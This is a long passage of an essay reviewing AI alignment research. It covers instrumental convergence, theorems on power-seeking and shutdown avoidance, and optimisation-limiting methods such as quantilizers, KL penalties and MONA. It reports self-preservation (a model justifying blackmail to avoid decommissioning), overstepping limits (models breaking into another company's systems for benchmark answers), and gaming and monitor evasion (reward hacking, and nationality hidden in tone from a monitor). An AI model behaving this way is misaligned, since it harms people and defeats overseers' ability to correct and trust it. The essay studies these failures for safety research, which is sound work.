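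The two accounts are less opposed than they seem. The narrow fix in the table is an example of poor generalisation, and Kutasov and colleagues found a better one only after trying many versions of the data. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) likewise reports fixes for ten problems, including deception and flattery. These fixes carried over to a benchmark not used in the search for them and to models up to 4.7 times larger, but the problems were ones that researchers already knew how to measure.

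A direct test of premise 4 would compare how well values and competence carry over when the situation changes in the same way. None of these studies makes that comparison. CoinRun does so on a small scale, and competence clearly carried over further than values. For large models, the evidence suggests that good behaviour can spread well beyond the training examples, but developers cannot yet predict when it will.

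Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. On this view, developers need a system to behave well in the situations it will actually meet, which is a much weaker requirement than having an objective that would stay good under unlimited optimisation. However, search makes those situations harder to list in advance, because a system that plans also influences which situations it meets.

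### Steps that many plans share

Premise 5 needs a reason to expect that a slightly wrong objective will lead to more than slightly wrong results. Steve Omohundro offered one in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Plans for very different goals have steps in common. Whether a system is trying to win at chess, cure a disease or make paperclips, it will usually do better with more money, computing power and knowledge, and worse if someone switches it off or gives it another goal. Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and break into other machines to copy itself.

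Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence because systems with different final goals converge on the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Such a system can harm people without being hostile to them, because people need the same resources and may want to switch it off. Competition also caused the harm in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the things the objective left out competed for resources with the things it included.

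A system will not necessarily take a step just because it would be useful. A route planner could deliver parcels faster if it controlled the traffic lights, but it will never propose taking control of them because it searches only over routes. For other systems, the step may require too many resources or carry too high a risk of getting caught. The argument that a system will take such steps becomes stronger as its search covers more kinds of action and it gets better at carrying them out.

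Training can also turn a useful step into a goal, so that an agent gathers more of a resource than it can use. Langosco and colleagues built a maze where an agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good policy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

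### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their setting is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees which state it is in and chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. It collects the reward attached to each state it visits. They define the power of a state s as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

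POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for state s, V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from s, and γ is the discount factor. A reward that comes one step later counts γ times as much, so an agent with γ close to 1 is far-sighted. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

An agent at a junction can go through one of two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to a hall with three rooms, where the agent can settle in any of them. The rewards for shutdown and for each room are random numbers between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, while the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three. Shutdown is the best of the four end points for only a quarter of the reward functions, so a far-sighted agent that acts optimally goes to the hall for the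 other three quarters.

The theorem uses a symmetry instead of random numbers. Any reward function's values can be shuffled among the states in every possible way. If the options available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the other action. Turner and colleagues prove that, under conditions of this kind, optimal policies tend to keep more options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown.

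The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies for real systems. The agent must act optimally, see the whole state of its environment and have a reward that depends on states, and the environment must have the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks are only partly observable. "Power" here means only access to options, which in Pac-Man amounts to staying away from the ghosts. The theorem does not imply that an agent will take options away from anyone else. That conclusion requires a further premise about scarce resources or about people who stand in the way.

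The theorem also counts reward functions without accounting for how likely an agent is to have each one. Krakovna and Kramar address part of this gap by applying a later version of the result to the training-compatible goal set. Their agent arrives in a new state where one action shuts it down and other actions lead to n states that it can revisit indefinitely. They prove that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of the n states produces a goal that favours avoiding shutdown and fits the training record equally well. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that favour avoiding it.

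Two of the assumptions Krakovna and Kramar list make shutdown look especially unattractive. No reward can be negative, and the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, while it collects the reward for another state every time it returns. With γ = 0.9, staying in one state for ever is worth ten times as much as a single visit. The table shows how often shutdown would be the best choice if the agent had three other states to settle in. It assumes that all four rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in the given range.

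| Range of possible rewards | Shutdown is the best choice |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.025% |
| −1 to 1 | 12.6% |
| −1 to 0 | 86% |

For the first row, the theorem guarantees only that shutdown is the best choice at most a quarter of the time, which greatly understates the agent's preference for continuing. In the last row, where every outcome is bad, the agent usually does best to stop. Whether an agent tends to avoid shutdown therefore depends on whether it generally has something to gain by continuing. A system with an ambitious goal usually does, while one that is penalised for every action may not.

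The proof also assumes that the shutdown state is new to the agent. If developers had trained the agent to accept shutdown, its goal would have to be consistent with that training, and the proof could not swap the rewards freely. The training would help prevent the agent from avoiding shutdown in situations similar to those it had practised. Whether it would do so in other situations depends on how the training generalises.

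### Do trained agents pursue goals like these?

Turner himself later criticised how people apply such theorems to trained systems. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward is mainly the signal that changes a network during training. When an action earns reward, the learning algorithm strengthens whatever computation produced the action. That computation may have had nothing to do with reward, so there is no general reason to expect the finished agent to seek reward. A theorem about policies that maximise a reward function may therefore tell us little about an agent that nobody has shown to maximise one.

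CoinRun supports Turner's objection that an agent may not pursue its training reward. Its agents were rewarded only for collecting coins, but they learned to run right. The objection is only partly reassuring, because the designers did not want that behaviour either. Krakovna and Kramar accept that an agent may not pursue the training reward, and apply the theorem to whatever goal it did learn. They still have to assume that the agent learned a goal, and that training in effect picks one at random from all the goals consistent with its training.

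Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) also applies to the second assumption. They mainly dispute the claim that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later, because so many goals would motivate such behaviour. They compare this to ordinary learning, where far more of the functions that fit a network's training data fail on new data than succeed. Counting those functions would lead us to expect that networks almost never generalise, yet they routinely do. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible bad outcomes is no evidence about the probability of one, unless we know how training selects among possible outcomes.

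Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that we should count settings of a network's parameters rather than functions, as the argument that training favours search does. Functions that generalise then account for more settings than functions that don't. Counting remains a usable method, but it no longer easily shows that harmful goals are likely. That would require showing that such goals take up a large share of parameter space, and nobody knows how to measure that for a large model.

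Researchers can observe which goals training selects in small agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. They trained most of the agents on one goal and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to calculate them, so the agents had coherent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between.

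Shape influenced those preferences more than colour did, with crosses having the strongest effect, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, such as a colour, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. The preferences were therefore far from random, which supports Belrose and Pope against reading n/(n + 1) as a probability. However, the biases that shaped the agents' goals came from the network and the order of its training, and were unrelated to what a designer might have wanted.

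Language models do sometimes reason in the way Omohundro described. In one transcript published by Kutasov and colleagues, a model with the goal of serving American interests justifies blackmail by arguing that it could no longer serve them if it were decommissioned. A search for ways to achieve that goal could have produced this reasoning. But Kutasov and colleagues favour another explanation, that the model takes the prompt to be the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as AIs in fiction tend to. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The blackmail would harm the engineer just as much under either explanation, but if this one is right, the model was close to its reference policy when it chose blackmail, and we can learn little about search from the incident.

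### Are effective plans dangerous in themselves?

Some writers make a stronger claim, that the danger lies in the plans themselves and hardly depends on the planner's goals. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all possible plans that would achieve some hugely ambitious technological feat, such as running a human mind on a computer at high speed. Shorter plans are more likely to be drawn. He expects that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because most ways to achieve something so difficult involve gathering resources and overcoming obstacles on a vast scale, and few of them leave people unharmed.

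*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by Veedrac, makes a similar case with a story. A very capable language model has no goals and only produces text. A user asks it how to get a lot of paperclips. A highly effective answer is a program that repeatedly calls the model and acts on its replies, so the model writes that program. When the user runs it, the result is an agent that pursues paperclips, although nobody set out to build one.

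How likely a successful plan is to be dangerous depends on the distribution from which plans are drawn. Suppose a model trained on human writing proposes ways to make a new medicine. One proposal in a million is dangerous because it involves something like large-scale theft or deception. Dangerous proposals succeed one time in a hundred, and ordinary ones only one time in a million. About 1 per cent of the successful proposals would be dangerous. If half of all proposals were dangerous, the figure would be 99.99 per cent. A language model that imitates people is closer to the first case, and Bensinger's random plan is closer to the second.

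But a search can lose this protection. If the same model made a hundred million proposals, we would expect about a hundred ordinary ones that succeed and one dangerous one. Picking at random among the successes would still give a dangerous plan only about 1 per cent of the time. But if the search ranks the successes by speed, and the dangerous plan is the fastest, it will choose a dangerous plan whenever it has found one, which is about 63 per cent of the time. The protection the reference policy gives therefore depends on how strongly the search selects and on whether the score favours dangerous plans.

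Turner's *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) raises a different objection. He distinguishes an agent that looks for plans an evaluator will rate highly from an agent that makes plans because of its own values. The first kind has a reason to find plans that fool the evaluator. The second kind's values guide which plans it thinks of, so it does not search all possible plans for the highest score. Similarly, the thought of taking the café lane never occurs to a driver who cares about pedestrians, so the driver never has to reject it. If capable AI systems work like the second kind, claims about the average effective plan do not apply to them.

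The objection works against the idea that any capable planner must search for extremes. Leela's network has learned to prefer safe moves, which is a modest example of how habits can restrain a planner. The objection is less reassuring about current practice, because best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning against a checker or a reward model both search for whatever an evaluator rates highly. Turner's alternative also depends on giving an agent the right values in a form that lasts in new situations, so it relies on solving the problem in premise 4.

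The mathematical results of 2026 count against the broadest version of Bensinger's claim. Resolving the Navier–Stokes question was an ambitious goal, and the plan that worked was to write proofs and check them. Mathematics may be unusual, because proving a theorem requires little from the outside world except computing time, while running a company or building a new kind of machine involves property, money and other people. The two OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems to get a benchmark's answers had a much smaller goal, but unauthorised access was an effective way to achieve it. The danger of a plan therefore seems to depend less on how ambitious the goal is than on what the system can reach and whether honest work is the easiest way to score.

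### Judgements of the present risk

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

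*Returning to ARC*, Christiano's post on why he has gone back to lead the Alignment Research Center, argues that penalising the bad behaviour developers notice may produce a model that still seeks reward and tries harder to avoid the penalty. When developers detect a problem, they usually regain control and retrain the model. A model that expects this has a reason to prevent both detection and retraining, and a sufficiently powerful one might succeed. This is instrumental convergence with reward as the final goal. Christiano thinks the evidence of the last few years has made such reward-seeking look more likely, which puts him at odds with a strong reading of Turner's argument. He sees no conceptual difference between a model that tries to hack into the company Hugging Face for reward and one that would try to take over the US government.

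Christiano gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and a similar overall probability of a takeover. The two figures measure different things, because developers might badly apply methods that work in principle. One commenter on the post was more pessimistic about the methods, writing that the recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates in all models, despite large differences in how much developers had invested in alignment.

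A person can think well of today's models and still worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and said he would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical person, but he was still very worried about the future.

In October 2026, METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Its best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe through misalignment had been low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' still-limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right,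 developers are relying mostly on the capability limits discussed under premise 2, which weaken as models become more capable.

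## Methods for keeping search close to trusted behaviour

Developers can also limit a search on purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, groups several such designs under the name "limited optimization". These designs could prevent specification gaming even when nobody would have noticed it in training. The simplest is a satisficer, which takes the first action whose value passes a threshold. But a satisficer doesn't favour familiar actions. If the threshold is a 12-minute trip, the route planner may return the high street or the café lane, depending on which it evaluates first.

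### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer ranks a reference policy's actions by score, then picks at random from the best fraction q of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, suggests using as the reference policy the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them.

Since the quantilizer squeezes all its probability into a fraction q of the reference policy's, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. As long as harm is never negative, it follows that

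expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million actions, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer then causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 actions, and it reaches that rate only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1 per cent. The bound holds for any kind of disaster and any objective, however badly chosen.

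The risk still accumulates. If each action is an independent choice, the chance of at least one disaster is as follows.

| Number of actions | Reference policy | Quantilizer, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |

Quantilizing each step separately gives weaker protection against harms that take several steps. If a disaster needs three steps in a row, each with a probability of one in 1,000 under the reference policy, the reference policy causes it once in a billion attempts. Quantilizing each step can raise each probability to one in ten, so the disaster happens once in 1,000 attempts. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, because the factor of 100 applies only once, but the system has to commit to a complete plan in advance. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends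 the idea to sequences of decisions in a world with finitely many states, and shows that computing the resulting policy is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation.

Best-of-100 sampling has the same worst-case bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, since it also makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The quantilizer gets slightly higher scores within that bound. If scores follow a normal curve, its choice averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. A comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that the important part of Taylor's work is the theorem that you can't do better than to quantilize if all you know about the true cost function is that the reference policy keeps it low on average.

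That condition is also the weak point. *When to use quantilization* defends it by arguing that teachers may forget to mention some failures in a reward function but ought not to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. People do leave out such mistakes, though. If one local driver in 100 speeds dangerously, and those drivers make the fastest deliveries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks drivers by speed will pick a dangerous one every time. The bound permits this because it only limits the chance of picking a dangerous driver to 100 times (1/q) the base rate of one in 100, which is 1.

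The bound is also weak for hard tasks. If only one in a billion of the plans that people would write achieves some goal, the quantilizer needs a q of around one in a billion to find such a plan reliably, and the bound then allows a billionfold increase in harm. *Embedded Agency* compares choosing q to turning a knob that seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

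It also objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI argues that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because that is an effective way to pass a threshold, but that a quantilizer will rarely build one if people rarely would. Both claims can be true, since a successor that does not quantilize need not be a maximiser.

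### KL penalties

With language models, the usual way to limit departures is a KL penalty. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where β sets the price of each nat of divergence. The best policy for this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, an answer with full reward gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over an answer with none.

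A KL limit protects against rare disasters much less well than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most 4.6 nats from its reference policy. But if the reference policy causes a disaster one time in a million, another policy within 4.6 nats of it could cause that disaster 38 per cent of the time, because a KL limit lets a policy concentrate all of its divergence on one kind of action.

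Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, identify a deeper problem. Developers want to keep a model close to trusted people, but they only have a base model that imitates people. Suppose a trusted person never does a certain harmful thing and the imitator does it one time in 1,000. The person is then only 0.001 nats from the imitator. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator is 0 nats from it but infinitely far from the person, because it sometimes does the harmful thing.

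The main theorem in the paper shows that even an ideal imitator would not close the gap. This imitator assigns an initial weight to every computer program that might be producing the person's actions, and halves that weight for each extra bit of the program's length.

1. Take any program that predicts the person well. A slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts whatever maximises reward.
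2. All the evidence so far fits both programs equally well, so it cannot change their relative weight. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program keeps 2^−Δ times the weight of the shorter one.
3. The imitator must therefore leave some probability for reward-maximising behaviour after the event, even if the person would never behave that way.
4. An optimiser can wait for the event and then behave as the longer program predicts. This costs it at most about Δ bits of KL divergence in total, however long it continues.

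If the extra instructions took 200 bits, they would average only 0.0002 bits per token over a million tokens. The theorem matters most when both the event and the reward function are simple to describe, because Δ is then small. More demonstrations help little, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

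The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy of the base model played a student, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. The agent received more reward when a separate sentiment model rated the student's replies as more positive. The teacher could depart from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. This limit was stricter than the usual per-token penalty, which the researchers had found hard to tune because it stopped restraining the agent once the agent found a good enough strategy.

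The teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty messages were unlikely under the base model at first, so the teacher used most of its budget on the first few. After that, the base model gave further empty messages a high probability, so they used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more turns into the conversation.

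When GPT-3.5 Turbo judged pairs of transcripts, it chose the unoptimised base model over the 10-nat teacher 84.7 per cent of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 88.7 per cent of the time. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the divergence per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers count the total divergence over a conversation.

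The experiment shows that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple pattern with a small one-off penalty, and that the pattern can be bad. It does not confirm the whole theory. In the theory, policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because a short program can specify them as "whatever maximises reward". Silence is simple for a different reason, and the agent was too weak to work out a reward-maximising plan in the theorem's sense. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator. The researchers left out one of their four 10-nat runs because its agent had not learned to earn much reward, so the 84.7 per cent figure comes only from runs in which optimisation worked.

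### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which would change the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator what to do.

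For example, one model might predict that the demonstrator turns left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, while another predicts 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator turns left with probability 0.4, turns right with 0.3 and asks with 0.3. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it unprompted.

As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the pessimistic imitator never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action. A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The ordinary imitator could not give this guarantee. The pessimistic imitator also asks for help less often as it learns. In a toy example, it had about half a million candidate models of a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average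 of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Only about 12,300 steps per run called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4 per cent of them.

Nobody can yet build this for a large language model, because the exact method requires comparing far too many models of the demonstrator. In the toy example, the researchers could list them all. A few separately trained networks might serve as a substitute, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. The system also needs people available to answer its questions, and an agent that stops to ask may be useless in an emergency.

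*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) applies pessimism to the environment instead of the demonstrator. An agent starts from a cautious policy that satisfies a safety constraint under every initially plausible model of the environment, and then learns online. The approach assumes somebody can supply such a policy. That may be reasonable for a robot with known joint limits, but it is much less so for a language model with internet access.

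### Sampling more without getting worse

To explain why best-of-N sampling gets worse at large N, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a bound on how far its choice falls short of a good comparison policy. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall is at most

C/N + √N × ε.

Here C measures how rare the comparison policy's answers are under the reference policy, and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers. The first term shrinks with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely, which can multiply the mean squared error by up to N. N therefore controls both how many candidates the search considers and how greedily it chooses among them.

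Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It gives each answer y the weight

w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where r(y) is the reward model's score, β sets the degree of caution, and λ is a cut-off chosen so that the weights average 1. Answers that score below λ get no weight. The algorithm estimates λ from a sample of answers, then goes through answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. Extra samples make it more likely that the algorithm accepts something, but they don't make it greedier.

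Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.005. The cut-off is then 0.9 and the largest weight is 20. Suppose also that one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score. The best of 10,000 samples is such an answer 63 per cent of the time, and the best of 100,000 almost always is. InferenceTimePessimism picks such an answer at most 0.2 per cent of the time, however many samples it draws, and its choices still score 0.97 on average. Like a quantilizer, it caps how much more likely any answer can become. A KL penalty also implies a cap, but that cap grows exponentially as β falls.

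Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, their method does as well as any method can in their setting, up to a constant factor. The right β depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

The researchers ran experiments with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, using 8,192 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-N with the weakest reward model reduced accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to the model's own accuracy, while InferenceTimePessimism left it about the same. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1 per cent and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4 per cent. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept N fixed. They suspect that best-of-N already does nearly as well as possible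 on tasks with right or wrong answers, and expect a larger difference on tasks such as judging whole proofs.

### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Limits on sampling do not change behaviour that a model has already learned. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by 32 to 170 per cent. Common countermeasures applied when the models were in use did not fully remove the gaming.

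Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change the training. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high reward at any later point, so an agent can learn to set up a reward hack many steps in advance. MONA strengthens an action only for

its immediate reward + an overseer's approval.

The overseer bases the approval on a forecast of how useful the action will be, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones in which each step looks good to the overseer. If a step is useful only because it sets up an exploit that the overseer has not foreseen, the agent gets no extra reward for it.

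Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on thorough tests it never saw. Both methods used the same rewards, so the improvement did not come from better supervision.

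In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten application, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

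The third setting is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data that a neural network with ordinary training exploited this loophole 91.5 per cent of the time. With MONA it never did so, and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

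These results used approval from an ideal overseer. Heath also tried learning the approval from examples, as a practical system would probably have to. The best run again showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, so it had probably learned little. An agent that seldom completes the task has little opportunity to hack it, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

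MONA fails if the approval depends on outcomes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and the hidden use of nationality returned. MONA also cannot prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as writing code that prints the expected answers. Developers have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge, and it is unclear how small those steps would need to be for a very capable system.

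### Training on situations that expose a wrong goal

MONA and the limits on sampling are meant to handle a flawed score, but goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the score is correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent it by training more often on situations where the intended goal and a proxy conflict.

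Their main example is a mouse that earns reward for finding cheese in a maze. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 out of 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most a thousandth of the available reward on average, so ordinary training may settle on this behaviour. If the cheese is always somewhere else after training, the mouse may lose nearly all of the reward.

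In minimax-regret training, an adversary tries to choose mazes where the agent's regret is large. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the agent actually gets. The corner-running mouse has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the mouse learns to look for cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within a small amount of the best possible worst-case regret, the agent's reward will be within that amount of optimal in any mixture of the same mazes.

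In two of the three experimental environments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless about 10 per cent of the training mazes separated the two goals. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough. The best adversary, which could edit mazes and knew the highest achievable reward in each, prevented this even when only one maze in 100,000 separated the goals.

Developers usually don't know the highest achievable reward and have to estimate it. In an environment with keys and chests, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used estimated regret. High rewards were hard to reach by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the estimates were misleading. An adversary also can't select a situation that its generator never produces. In the main experiments, the edits never turned an ordinary maze into one that separated the goals. When the researchers allowed such edits, training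 could succeed even without starting examples.

Adversarial training assumes that the reward is correct in unusual situations. If a route planner's reward counted only minutes, the adversary would look for towns where the planner was slower than it could be, and training on those towns would teach the planner to use pedestrian streets more reliably.

### What the limits leave to learned search

Quantilizers and InferenceTimePessimism apply most naturally to search that engineers add to a model, where they control the selection. KL penalties, MONA and minimax regret change how a model is trained. None of these methods removes a search that a network has learned to run internally.

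Limiting outputs still has some effect on such a network. If the network is the reference policy, a quantilizer's rate of harm is at most 1/q times the network's, whatever happens inside the network. But tests in familiar situations may not reveal the network's rate of harm in new ones, which would leave the quantilizer's limit unknown there too. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in MONA. It removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for multi-step hacks, but a model that has acquired goals in some other way may still plan them. Minimax regret comes closest to dealing with learned search, because it influences which objective a network learns, but its experiments did not examine whether the agents searched.

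### The cost in new ideas

A rule that makes unfamiliar actions unlikely limits good ones as well as bad ones. With q = 0.01 and a human reference policy, a quantilizer would play AlphaGo's one-in-10,000 move 37 at most 1 per cent of the time. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would also make the move difficult or impossible to learn, because its value surprised the experts who would have had to approve it. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

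The methods differ in what they exclude. MONA allows more than imitation does, because judging a plan is often easier than devising one. A pessimistic imitator can learn an unfamiliar action if it asks for help and the demonstrator takes that action, but this works only for ideas the demonstrator has. The DeepMind report warns that a naive version of limited optimisation could produce agents that cannot plan far ahead, which would rule out many of the uses people want.

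Developers may be able to preserve more of a search's usefulness by limiting only some kinds of action. MIRI mentions a version of quantilization that keeps a system's impact low in one chosen domain without requiring low impact everywhere. A system that looks for proofs could then try any argument, because a checker tests the result, but use the network only in ways close to what a trusted person would do. Designers still have to choose correctly which actions to limit, and the search may find a way around those limits that they did not consider.

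Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and better monitoring would be less burdensome. They suggested an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and do not trust the monitor to catch them all. The general advice looks less secure after the 2026 incident in which models under evaluation broke into another company's systems.
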